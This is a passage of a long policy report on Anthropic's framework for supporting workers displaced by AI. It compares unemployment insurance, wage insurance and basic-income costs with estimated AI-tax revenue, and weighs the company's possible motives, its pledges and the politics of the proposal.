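Unemployment insurance would provide most of the second tier's support. It covers people who lose a job through no fault of their own and who earned enough beforehand, for up to 26 weeks in most states. The Department of Labor reports that the average benefit was $492 a week in the year to July 2026. At that rate, 26 weeks of benefits would total about $12,800. A 13-week extension would add about $6,400, and a 20-week extension about $9,800. Even though unemployment was low, 36% of recipients used up their benefits before finding a job.

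Anthropic says that extended benefits helped families pay for essentials in the Great Recession and the pandemic, and did little to discourage people from looking for work, which is the usual objection to them. It relies partly on research by the economist Peter Ganong and colleagues. In *Spending and Job Search Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits*, they used bank records to follow people who received the extra $600 a week that Congress added to benefits in 2020. A person who had earned $800 a week and would normally have received $400 in benefits could get $1,000 without working. Spending rose considerably while the supplement lasted, and the supplement had only a small effect on how quickly people found jobs.

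This was a severe test of whether generous benefits keep people from working. But it tested larger payments more than longer ones, and it took place during a pandemic, when jobs were scarce and people knew the supplement was temporary. Acosta, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations*, studied longer benefits directly, using five decades of state data and differences in the Extended Benefits rules states had chosen. They found that extending benefits raised the unemployment rate substantially when benefits were short, but had minimal effects when they already lasted a long time, as in the Great Recession.

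The first extension beyond 26 weeks might therefore discourage more job search than Anthropic suggests. It could also affect the unemployment rate, which serves as the trigger. People generally have to look for work to draw benefits, so longer benefits keep some of them counted as unemployed. When benefits run out and they stop looking, the rate can fall, and a government could mistake that for a recovery.

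Another obstacle is that many states still run unemployment insurance on old computer systems. Anthropic points out that during the pandemic these systems took months to put emergency extensions into effect and made billions of dollars in improper payments. It wants states to modernize them before the next shock.

#### Payments after unemployment insurance runs out

Anthropic's basic-needs payments would go to displaced workers who have used up their unemployment benefits and to people entering the labor market who have searched for some time without finding a job. The monthly payments would help with food, housing and health care, through either a new program or existing ones. People who took jobs in fields with labor shortages, such as nursing, teaching or child care, would get more.

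Research that Anthropic cites shows that families' spending drops sharply when unemployment benefits end and that other programs only partly fill the gap. The payments are the only cash support in the first two tiers that would clearly reach a graduate who has never had a job. But young people would have to wait until unemployment was near 10% and then show that they had been looking for work. In the earlier example, the 5 people who stopped looking would have little effect on the trigger, and any new graduates among them might also fail the job-search test.

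### When work doesn't come back

The third tier begins by expanding the same programs. Anthropic would consider extending unemployment insurance automatically as conditions got worse, raising the caps on wage insurance, and opening basic-needs payments to underemployed people and those who had never qualified for unemployment insurance.

As the extensions lengthened, benefits would move toward a common floor. Suppose a former accountant receives $800 a week and a former cashier $300, and the government gradually moves both to $450. Anthropic argues that it is hard to justify basing people's benefits on their old pay when they have been out of work for years. That seems fair over ten years, but less so in the first year or two, when the accountant still has a mortgage based on the old salary. Anthropic gives no timetable for the change or amount for the floor.

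A common floor could lead to a universal basic income, which people would receive without having to prove that they had lost a job to AI or were looking for work. A parent at home or an underpaid employee would receive the same payment as a displaced worker. The drawback is that much of the money would go to people who hadn't lost anything.

The largest recent US trial of regular cash payments gave 1,000 people with low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's Sam Altman helped fund, ran the trial from 2020 to 2023 and gave a randomly chosen comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Those who got $1,000 worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labor market. Their income from other sources was about $1,500 a year lower, but counting both groups' payments,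 they were still about $9,900 a year better off. They used most of the extra time for leisure, and the researchers found no improvement in the quality of their jobs.

The trial's results suggest that cash alone doesn't lead people to better work, but they also don't support the fear that most people would quit. If there were far too few jobs, as in the third tier, a small drop in hours might be harmless because somebody else could do the work. The trial can't show how people would respond to lifelong payments to everybody, or to the taxes that would pay for them. $1,000 a month is also less than half the average unemployment benefit, so it would not replace a lost salary.

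Anthropic would also spend part of any surplus from AI on jobs working with people in fields that have long been short of workers, such as teaching and health care. This is closer to Casar's jobs program, though Anthropic presents it as an addition to income support. Anthropic concedes that keeping paid work available for its own sake rests on a value judgment that not everyone shares.

### Early measures that could do harm later

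Anthropic's warning about "entrenching the link between income and employment" applies most clearly to wage insurance, which pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. Suppose 100 people lose their jobs. In an ordinary downturn, 80 of them might find lower-paid work and receive payments. If only 20 can find work, the program pays only those 20, who are already better off than the other 80, so expanding it would widen the gap between the two groups.

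If a retention credit is a company's only reason to keep a role, the people in it may spend several years learning work that has no future. Young people might also train for those roles, a problem Rebelo and colleagues found with a permanent robot tax. Employers and staff who depended on the credit would have a strong reason to oppose ending it. Training grants carry less of this risk, but a course is a poor use of time and money if machines can do the job by the time the student finishes.

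Anthropic expects to phase out some first- and second-tier measures if conditions move toward the third tier. But it lists wage insurance among the programs to expand in that tier, with higher caps and longer payments, even though only people with jobs can receive it. These positions are compatible if wage insurance is one of several programs and people without jobs have enough to live on, but not if it takes money from a common floor or a basic income.

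The government would also have to work out whether the job losses were temporary or lasting. A year into a slump, the unemployment rate could be the same in either case. A better sign of lasting displacement would be output and profits growing for several years while employment and labor's share of income kept falling, but waiting for that evidence would mean running the temporary programs for just as long. Ending them too early would be worse for the people who depended on them, especially if Congress had not yet agreed on a replacement.

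## How much a tax would raise against what support would cost

Anthropic's framework puts no dollar figures on its taxes or its support programs, but two simple formulas give a first idea of whether one could pay for the other:

revenue = tax rate × taxable AI sales × (1 − share of sales lost)

cost = number of recipients × yearly payment

The totals below are rough calculations from published figures, not official estimates. Some inputs could be wrong by a third or more, but most of the gaps between revenue and cost are much larger than that.

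### What AI companies sell today

Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A run rate scales a recent period's sales up to a full year, so for a company growing this fast it is far higher than actual revenue. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026), and $17 billion in the third quarter. Its run rate rose by $10 billion in October alone, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026).

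OpenAI's revenue is less certain. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in late September. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives about $50 billion for the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. The lower figure fits better with The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. At $70 billion a year, September would have brought in $5.8 billion, more than half of that quarter's revenue. The higher figure may include something else, such as signed contracts that customers have not started paying for.

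By the lower figure, the two companies together sell about $131 billion a year. A US tax might not cover all of it. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the US, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). If the tax applied only to sales to American customers, and OpenAI had the same share of foreign sales, which is a guess, the taxable amount would be about $87 billion.

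The tax would also reduce sales, as some customers used less AI or switched to untaxed models. The last column below assumes that each percentage point of tax reduces sales by 1%, as in the earlier example of employers' spending on AI.

| Tax rate | All sales worldwide | US sales only | US sales, after losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $3.9 billion | $2.6 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 10% | $13.1 billion | $8.7 billion | $7.9 billion |
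| 30% | $39.3 billion | $26.2 billion | $18.3 billion |

The table leaves out Google, Microsoft and every other seller of AI. If their combined AI sales equaled those of the companies in the table, all of these sums would double. But adding the cloud companies' AI revenue would count some sales twice, because partners such as Amazon and Google handled about 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend exempting business customers, which would reduce the tax revenue much further. Subscriptions brought in less than 20% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and some subscribers are probably businesses. A 10% tax on a fifth of Anthropic's current sales would raise $1.6 billion a year worldwide.

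Even without that exemption, a 3% tax would raise little compared with what some of its supporters want to fund. Amodei mentioned that rate in 2025, and it is the starting rate on revenue in Casar's bill, which would pay for public jobs. If each job cost $50,000 a year, including health coverage and supervision, the tax would pay for between 51,000 and 79,000 jobs. The bill's rates would have to rise a great deal for it to fund jobs for millions of people, as its New Deal model did.

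### Three kinds of support

The cheapest of three possible programs, one the size of Trade Adjustment Assistance, would cost about $700 million a year. A 3% tax would raise several times that much, even after losses.

The cost of unemployment benefits at 10% unemployment is harder to estimate, because many unemployed people don't receive them. In a labor force of about 170 million, 17 million people would be out of work. The average benefit of $492 a week comes to about $25,600 a year. In July 2026, about a quarter of unemployed people were drawing regular benefits. The share rises in a recession, because more of the unemployed have lost their jobs rather than quit and Congress usually extends benefits. If half of the 17 million drew benefits at any one time, the cost would be $217 billion a year. It would be $109 billion if a quarter did and $435 billion if all did.

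Past spending suggests that half is a reasonable guess. In fiscal 2010, when unemployment averaged close to 10%, federal and state governments spent roughly $160 billion on unemployment benefits, or about $240 billion in today's dollars. Existing employer taxes already pay for part of the system. At the July number of claims, benefits cost about $48 billion a year, so the new money needed would be closer to $170 billion.

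The third program would pay every adult $1,000 a month. The US has about 270 million adults, so this would cost $3.2 trillion a year.

| Support | Yearly cost | AI sales needed at a 10% tax | Compared with today's $131 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program the size of Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.7 billion | $7 billion | About 5% |
| Unemployment benefits at 10% unemployment | $217 billion | $2.2 trillion | 17 times |
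| $1,000 a month for every adult | $3.2 trillion | $32 trillion | About 250 times |

The last row would require AI sales about as large as the whole US economy. A higher rate wouldn't raise enough money, since even a 100% tax on everything Anthropic and OpenAI sell would give each adult about $40 a month, assuming the companies lost no customers.

A tax on AI could currently pay for some of the first tier's support but very little of the second's. With $7.9 billion a year, the government could give a $1,000 capital account to each of the roughly 4 million Americans who turn 18 each year and spend the rest on retraining about 190,000 people, at trade assistance's 2021 cost per participant. Opening accounts for all working-age adults at once would cost more than $200 billion.

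This is awkward for Anthropic's framework, which considers new taxes only in the third tier. The support that a tax could pay for now is in an earlier tier, where Anthropic doesn't suggest one. This order is defensible because Congress can find a few billion dollars without a new tax. But the third tier then depends on AI sales growing enormously before the money is needed.

### What others have estimated

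Published revenue estimates are scarce, partly because so many proposals don't specify a tax rate. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) found in May that most proposals were still vague. For example, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wanted AI companies to contribute to a fund for workers but hadn't said how much or whether the contribution would be a tax.

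Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California, proposed charging large corporate users "a fraction of a cent" per unit of data. Nobody can estimate the revenue from his plan without knowing which fraction he meant. At $10 per million tokens, one token costs a thousandth of a cent. A tax of a tenth of a cent per token would be 100 times that price, while a 10% tax would be one ten-thousandth of a cent.

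Researchers have done more work on the cost of support. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, by the economist Robert Litan, which Brookings published in October 2026, sets out the costs of protecting workers from the disruption AI causes in the labor market. Insurance of this general kind could plausibly be affordable, because it pays only people who have suffered a loss, and only for a time. The old US wage insurance program, for comparison, paid each worker at most $10,000 in total. The $7.9 billion from a 10% tax could pay that maximum to 790,000 people a year. If several million people a year needed help, or if most of them couldn't find another job, the same tax would fall far short.

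Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania and a member of Anthropic's advisory council, proposes two kinds of support in *Resilient by Design*. Insurance would cover displaced workers if AI raises unemployment only briefly, and an income guarantee would take over if unemployment is widespread and lasting. The cost of the insurance grows with the number of people who lose work, while a guarantee for everybody costs the same however many do.

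### If AI sales grew many times over

Comparing third-tier costs with today's AI sales is a little unfair to Anthropic, because it expects the third tier only if AI has transformed the economy. Sales are now $131 billion and would have to double about four times to reach the $2.2 trillion in the table, or about eight times to reach $32 trillion. Four doublings are conceivable within a few years. Anthropic's run rate grew by 14% in October, a pace that would double its sales in less than six months. But Anthropic warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*), and OpenAI's sales have already gone two months without growing.

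Anthropic's spending plans also imply much larger sales, though not yet trillions of dollars. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of its purchase and lease commitments by the end of 2030, or a little over $100 billion a year, and would need annual sales above that to make a profit.

Amodei's imagined $3 trillion a year for AI companies, chipmakers and the firms that build on them is a better test of the third tier. It is a generous base for a US tax because it includes chips that AI companies buy to make their own products and, presumably, sales to other countries. A 10% tax on all of it would raise $300 billion before losses, enough to cover unemployment benefits at 10% unemployment but only $93 a month per adult as a universal payment.

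Paying only people without jobs would be much cheaper. At 25% unemployment, the level of 1933, about 42.5 million people would be out of work:

- Giving each of them $1,000 a month would cost $510 billion, which would take a 17% tax on $3 trillion of sales, or about 22% after allowing for lost sales.
- Giving each of them today's average unemployment benefit would cost $1.09 trillion, which would take a 36% tax if no sales were lost.

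With the losses assumed here, no tax rate would raise enough for the second option. Revenue would peak at $750 billion with a 50% tax and fall at higher rates. Employers could respond less to the tax than assumed if they had no good substitute for AI by then, so the $750 billion limit is much less certain than the costs.

#### Why growth alone doesn't close the gap

A tax on AI sales might not raise enough to support the workers AI displaces. If a company replaces a clerk who costs $70,000 a year with AI that costs $20,000, a 10% tax on the AI raises $2,000, while an average unemployment benefit for a full year costs $25,600. The rate would have to be 128% for the tax on that AI to cover the clerk's benefit. A million such replacements would require the same rate, because revenue and support costs would grow by the same factor.

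The tax can pay for the support only if it also covers a lot of AI use that doesn't put anyone out of work, such as medical research or help for people who keep their jobs. This is a practical argument for taxing AI use broadly rather than taxing only automation. If AI became cheaper, a percentage tax would raise less, but displaced workers would need just as much money.

Displacement would also reduce the government's existing tax revenue. Bloomberg Government cites a worst-case estimate from Windfall Trust that tax revenue in developed countries could fall by 15%. The US federal government collects roughly $5.5 trillion a year, so a fall of that size would cost it more than $800 billion a year. A 10% tax on $3 trillion of AI sales would raise $300 billion, less than half of that loss, leaving nothing for new support.

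#### A less extreme case

Displacement could be serious without reaching the third tier. In July 2026, the economists Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner published *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, which sets out long-term budget scenarios for AI based on projections by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). In the most severe scenario, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. The economists present it as an illustration and don't say how likely it is.

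Six percent of American workers is about 10 million people. Giving each of them $1,000 a month would cost $120 billion a year. To raise that much, a 10% tax would require $1.2 trillion of AI sales, about nine times today's level. But the unemployment rate in this scenario rises by only two percentage points, from today's 4% to about 6%, because most of those people leave the labor force. Since the unemployment rate is Anthropic's main trigger, the country would be only near the first tier with 10 million fewer people in work.

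### A wider tax base

The broader taxes on Anthropic's list could raise far more than a tax on AI companies. Americans spend more than $20 trillion a year on goods and services. If a consumption tax covered half of that and people didn't change what they bought, each percentage point would raise about $100 billion. A tax of about 2.2% would then pay for unemployment benefits at 10% unemployment, and the universal payment would require a tax of 32%.

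The net transfer between people would be much smaller than $3.2 trillion, because the people who receive the payment would also pay the tax. Someone who spends $40,000 a year, half of it on taxable purchases, would pay $6,400 in tax and receive $12,000, for a net gain of $5,600. Someone who spends $100,000, also half of it on taxable purchases, would pay $16,000 and end up $4,000 worse off. The government would still have to collect the full $3.2 trillion.

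Corporate tax could raise less. The CBO estimated that it would bring in $404 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government. To raise another $217 billion, Congress would have to increase the rate from 21% to about 32%, assuming profits didn't change. The universal payment would cost eight times what the corporate tax now collects. At the rate in Salinas's bill, a tax on data centers' electricity would raise even less. The whole country uses a little over 4 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, so one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise little more than $40 billion even if data centers used all of it.

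The main obstacle to the wider taxes is political. Lockwood told Bloomberg Government that a consumption tax could raise a lot if earnings from work collapsed while people kept spending, but a new one would be unpopular in the US. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, head of the center-right think tank American Action Forum, said Congress wouldn't pass an increase in the capital gains tax. A tax on AI companies may be easier to pass because it appears to fall on somebody else, which is also why it would raise little compared with the cost of support.

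### Borrowing or saving for a slump

If high unemployment lasted only a year or two, the government could borrow to pay for support. Two years of extra unemployment benefits at $170 billion a year would add $340 billion to the federal debt, or about 1% of GDP. At 4% interest, that debt would cost $13.6 billion a year. A 10% tax on all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's current sales would raise slightly less than that, so it could nearly cover the interest even though it couldn't pay for second-tier support directly. The full debt would be larger, because a recession also reduces tax receipts.

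Borrowing wouldn't work for a universal payment because it would add about 10% of GDP to the debt every year. The debt is already large, and Dynan and colleagues cite CBO projections that it will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in three decades.

Dynan and colleagues also find that faster growth would help the budget less reliably than it first appears. If AI added half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in most of the private economy, GDP would be about 16% larger after thirty years and the debt would be 39 percentage points of GDP lower than projected. Thirty of those points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only two from higher revenue relative to GDP. Social Security payments to people who have already retired, for example, rise with prices, not wages. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let so many programs shrink relative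 to the economy, since it generally has not in the past. If Congress kept them in line with GDP, much of the expected saving would disappear, along with the room to borrow for displaced workers.

Congress could also start saving before a slump. Gabriel Weinberg's *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now* proposes collecting a tax immediately, such as a 10% surcharge on token charges. The law would reserve the money for displaced workers but leave the decision about how to spend it for later. Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, says his company would be willing to pay such a tax.

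He chose 10% as an example because it would roughly match the rate employers pay in payroll taxes. But the surcharge on the $20,000 of AI in the earlier example is $2,000, less than half the $4,590 an employer pays in Social Security and Medicare taxes on a $60,000 salary.

How long the fund could pay for the extra unemployment benefits would depend on AI sales and on when the slump came. If AI sales stayed at $131 billion, five years of the surcharge would raise about $65 billion, enough to cover less than five months of the benefits. If sales doubled every year, the fund would hold about $400 billion, enough for more than two years, but over half of that would arrive in the fifth year. If the slump came in the second or third year, the fund would be nearly empty. Anthropic's framework would not create such a fund, because it leaves new taxes to the third tier.

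## Why a company would ask to be taxed, and how others responded

At Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion, the 3% tax that Amodei suggested in 2025 would cost the company about $2.4 billion a year. That is small next to the cost of supporting displaced workers, but it is still odd for a company to volunteer to pay it. Anthropic may sincerely worry about job losses, want rules that also bind its competitors, hope to avoid a harsher policy, or want to look good before selling shares, and all of these could be true at once.

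Democracy Now!'s *Anthropic Confidentially Files for IPO* (2026), published eight days before the framework, reported both Anthropic's plan to sell shares and Senator Sanders's plan to tax AI companies' stock.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | OpenAI proposes a public wealth fund and taxes on AI-driven returns and automated labor |
| Late May | Anthropic raises $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion |
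| 1 June | Anthropic files confidentially to sell shares to the public |
| By 2 June | Sanders announces his 50% stock tax |
| 8 June | OpenAI publishes goals that include sharing AI's gains widely |
| 10 June | Anthropic publishes the framework, Amodei publishes his essay, and President Trump talks about AI companies "giving back" |
| 18 June | Sanders releases the text of his bill |

### Concern about job losses

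Amodei explains that the danger is real and the public should hear about it. In the June essay, he says people are worried because they correctly see the risks, and he calls their reaction "democratic accountability working as it should". He rejects the view, which he says is popular in the industry, that AI has a PR problem and needs better marketing. On the web page introducing the framework, Anthropic says it takes no satisfaction in contributing to job displacement.

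His record gives this some support, since he suggested the token tax a year before Anthropic filed to sell shares and Sanders announced his plan. Warnings like his also carry risks for Anthropic, which told investors that its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). The company also said in the filing that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

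But a warning about job losses can also advertise Anthropic's shares to investors. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company has boasted of a possible market of $30 trillion. That is nearly the size of the US economy, so it presumably includes much of what employers now spend on wages. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse the company of hype. The accusation doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, but it does mean that making the forecast is weak evidence of his sincerity.

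Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, points out that the filing lists job displacement as a financial risk to Anthropic but leaves out the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. He wants Anthropic to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" about that harm. He has an interest in the idea, since he runs a register of AI harms, now with 103 entries, that would supply much of the content.

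A prospectus exists to warn investors, so its focus on them is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. Chakravorti makes a stronger argument about the company's legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti says its disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. Amodei did the same in June when he said that Anthropic always helps customers find uses for AI that don't involve cutting staff, but gave no figure for how many jobs this has saved.

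Because of its legal form, Anthropic also cannot claim that it must put shareholders' returns first. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated public purpose. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust generally chooses a majority of the board, so outside investors would find it hard to stop Anthropic from backing a tax that reduced their returns.

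### Rules that also bind competitors

Anthropic is open about this motive. It argues that voluntary action by companies can't replace a government response that holds them all "to the same standard". The remark is about employers that could retrain their staff instead of dismissing them, but the same reasoning applies to AI developers. A developer that paid 3% of its revenue to displaced workers while its competitors paid nothing would have to raise its prices or accept lower profits.

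The company takes the same position on safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share-sale filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow AI development only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the filing plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety.

Critics call proposals like this regulatory capture, in which a company helps write rules that hurt its competitors or protect itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges the charge and answers that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit".

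The charge of regulatory capture is fairly weak against a tax on AI revenue. Capture usually works through fixed costs that only large companies can afford, but a tax set as a percentage of revenue grows with sales. Such a tax would also weigh most on companies that sell little besides AI, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, while Google could pay it out of its advertising profits.

Some versions of the tax could benefit Anthropic. If the law required every developer to have outside auditors certify its token counts, a small developer might pay almost as much for the audit as a large one. Anthropic would also gain if the tax covered companies that run open-weight models on their own servers, because customers would lose an untaxed alternative. Anthropic did not propose either provision in its framework.

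### Avoiding something harsher

Amodei made this argument himself in a January essay, warning billionaires that if they opposed a well-designed tax, they would get one "designed by a mob". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*, from late May, was more suspicious and grouped Amodei with other rich technology leaders who were offering their own solutions to inequality in the hope of preventing a revolt against their fortunes.

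Amodei makes a milder version of the argument in his June essay, where he writes that public hostility to data centers is largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety. He expects that anxiety to keep surfacing indirectly unless the country finds convincing answers to it. On this view, support for displaced workers would also protect the AI industry from measures such as bans on new data centers.

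Anthropic had a strong financial reason to prefer a modest tax to Sanders's plan. At the valuation investors had just given it, half of the company was worth about $480 billion. A 3% tax on its revenue for the first half of 2026 would have been about $490 million, roughly a thousandth of that. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the tax would recur annually and Anthropic's sales were growing fast. But even at October's run rate, the tax would take almost 200 years to total $480 billion.

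Sanders can't have inspired the idea, since Anthropic had published most of its candidate taxes in October 2025. His announcement could have affected the timing or wording of the framework. But if Anthropic mainly wanted to stop him, it was careless to list public wealth funds among its third-tier options, because Sanders then cited the company as a supporter of such a fund.

This motive would also be weak evidence about whether the tax is a good idea, since a company can support a sensible tax because it fears a worse one.

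### Public standing before the share sale

On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted draft paperwork to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which gave it the option to sell shares after the agency's review. The framework followed nine days later. There is no direct evidence that one led to the other, and a promise to pay more tax wouldn't obviously attract investors.

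A good reputation can still be worth money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible behavior helps a company recruit. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead over competitors for its mission.

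Karpf thinks this can't work. He grants that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and says it is good that Amodei admits it. But in a shorter piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he writes that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". His evidence is that Amodei didn't delay the share sale even though he was very worried about the pace of AI.

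Karpf was writing about Amodei's September plan to slow AI development, not about taxes. He objects that outside monitors can do little unless the government can punish a company that ignores them, as it can with banks. Companies must pay a tax by law, so his objection applies more to Anthropic's voluntary pledges than to a tax.

What Anthropic said in June doesn't show which motive matters most, because being "ready and willing" to pay costs the company nothing until Congress passes a tax. Support for a particular bill would be better evidence. Anthropic has backed state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Amodei's June essay. But it did not respond when Fortune asked in September whether it supported the AI taxes before Congress.

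### What Anthropic promised without a law

Anthropic's two one-time pledges in June totaled $350 million, about 14% of what a 3% tax would cost it in one year at October's rate of sales. The company also says it is willing to help fund the policies it recommends, including some that private firms don't normally pay for, but it hasn't named an amount. Separately, it has promised to cover increases in electricity prices that its data centers cause.

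#### The research fund

The larger pledge is $200 million for outside research on how to prepare society for AI's economic effects. Anthropic published its plans on 22 July and invited applications. According to Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, and none will be below $1 million. At those sizes, the fund would cover about 7 to 40 projects. Universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits can apply from any country, but individuals can't apply on their own.

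The fund grew out of a program Anthropic started a year earlier. The company says the program showed that it has trouble managing many small grants. It now prefers large randomized trials and ambitious pilots, and it wants researchers to share results along the way, because AI may change the economy faster than academic journals publish.

| Priority | Examples of what the fund might pay for |
|---|---|
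| AI in the workplace | Trials comparing AI systems that workers help to design with systems that managers impose |
| Help with changing jobs | A "fire drill" that rapidly expands training programs across one state |
| Income support | Unemployment benefits with triggers tied to an industry or occupation, and long trials of a livable basic income |
| Workers' stakes in AI's growth | Trials of capital accounts, and payments to residents who live near AI data centers |
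| Public investment | Guaranteed jobs for displaced or long-term unemployed workers |

Several of these would fill gaps in the framework. A trigger tied to an occupation, for example, could start support for customer service workers while national unemployment was still 4%. A trial of a livable basic income would test how people respond to payments that cover their living costs, which a trial of $1,000 a month could not.

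The agenda mentions corporate taxes, which the framework does not, along with capital gains and token taxes. Anthropic admits that "we lack evidence" on who would bear the cost of such taxes and how their design would affect revenue and the use of AI. It invites studies that compare different tax bases.

The tax studies will be among the hardest to do. Researchers can give capital accounts to 5,000 randomly chosen people and compare them with 5,000 others, but they can't randomly assign half the country's AI companies to a token tax. They would probably have to study state taxes, such as Virginia's on data center electricity, or taxes abroad. Anthropic would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be choosing which research to fund on taxes it might have to pay. Academics without industry money would need to check the results.

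#### The fellowship program

The other $150 million pays for Claude Corps, which will place 1,000 people at the start of their careers in more than 400 nonprofits for a year. Cabili (2026), in *Anthropic is committing $150 million to place AI fellows inside U.S. nonprofits*, reports that each fellow gets a salary of $85,000, with a $10,000 grant on top. Salaries and grants for 1,000 fellows would total $95 million, which leaves $55 million for training, benefits and running the program. Applications for the first 100 places closed on 17 July, and those fellows were due to start in October.

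Anthropic funds the program and sets its strategy. CodePath, a nonprofit that teaches technology skills, recruits and employs the fellows, and Social Finance helps measure the results, according to Anthropic's *Program overview*. The fellows' job is to help their hosts use Claude in fields such as public health, housing and education.

Claude Corps would help young people who can't get a first job, the group that shows the clearest signs of trouble so far. But 1,000 places are very few when about 4 million people in the country turn 18 each year. The program also trains nonprofits to use Anthropic's product, and some of them may become paying customers. The Associated Press story on the launch, *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026), included the quotation "The fox can't guard the henhouse" in its headline.

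#### Amodei's later essays

Since June, Amodei has campaigned much harder for safety rules than for taxes. His September essay lists "serious economic disruption" as one of AI's main risks and links to economic scenarios from Anthropic. *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) covered those scenarios that month. But the essay's three-step plan is about slowing AI development. It starts with evaluators inside AI companies, followed by coordination among democratic countries and then with the rest of the world.

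The November essay proposes five principles for legislation, none of which concerns taxes or displaced workers. The principles cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through each of them and also has no heading on jobs or taxes.

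The change of emphasis has an innocent explanation. Amodei became convinced over the summer that AI was advancing drastically faster and that a group of badly behaved AI agents could soon do enormous damage. Slower development would also give workers and governments more time to adapt. Still, he has now written two essays about laws he wants and has added nothing on tax to the one sentence he wrote in June. In September, he committed Anthropic to the first step of his plan without waiting for its competitors, but the company has made no similar commitment to contribute a share of its revenue.

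### Other AI companies and President Trump

In April, before Anthropic's framework came out, OpenAI released proposals that included taxes on returns from AI and on automated labor, a public wealth fund, and a four-day workweek. In goals published two days before the framework, OpenAI said that people should share widely in AI's gains. Around the same time, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sanders to discuss giving the public a stake in AI companies, as Huamani reports.

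Altman has also moved away from cash payments. He used to favor a universal basic income but now prefers "universal basic compute", which would give everyone access to AI's productive power. This would help displaced workers pay the rent only if they could sell the computing power or earn money with it. In late May, Altman said that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely. That same week, OpenAI's foundation committed $250 million to help workers and communities cope with AI and to test ways of sharing the gains.

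Other technology billionaires were less interested in new taxes. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, called for the federal government to send people generous checks and argued that robots would produce enough growth to prevent inflation. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said that doubling his own taxes wouldn't help a teacher in Queens, but that the lower-earning half of Americans should pay no federal income tax. That tax cut would not help someone who had lost all their income.

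President Trump supports contributions from AI companies as long as they are voluntary. On the day Anthropic published its framework, he told reporters he would soon meet the heads of several AI companies to discuss "giving back something to the public". He said the public would become "very rich" and that he expected the companies to agree, in part because doing so would make AI popular.

Voluntary giving would put the most generous companies at a disadvantage, and it would depend on companies' goodwill in the years when displaced workers would need the money most.

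### Supporters and opponents in politics

The main plans in Congress have come from the left: Casar's tax on tokens and revenue, the data center taxes from Wyden and Warren, and Sanders's stock tax. State politicians have proposed taxes too. Mallory McMorrow, a Democratic state senator in Michigan, wants a token tax on commercial uses of AI to pay for apprenticeships, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Korinek and Lockwood, by contrast, advise exempting businesses.

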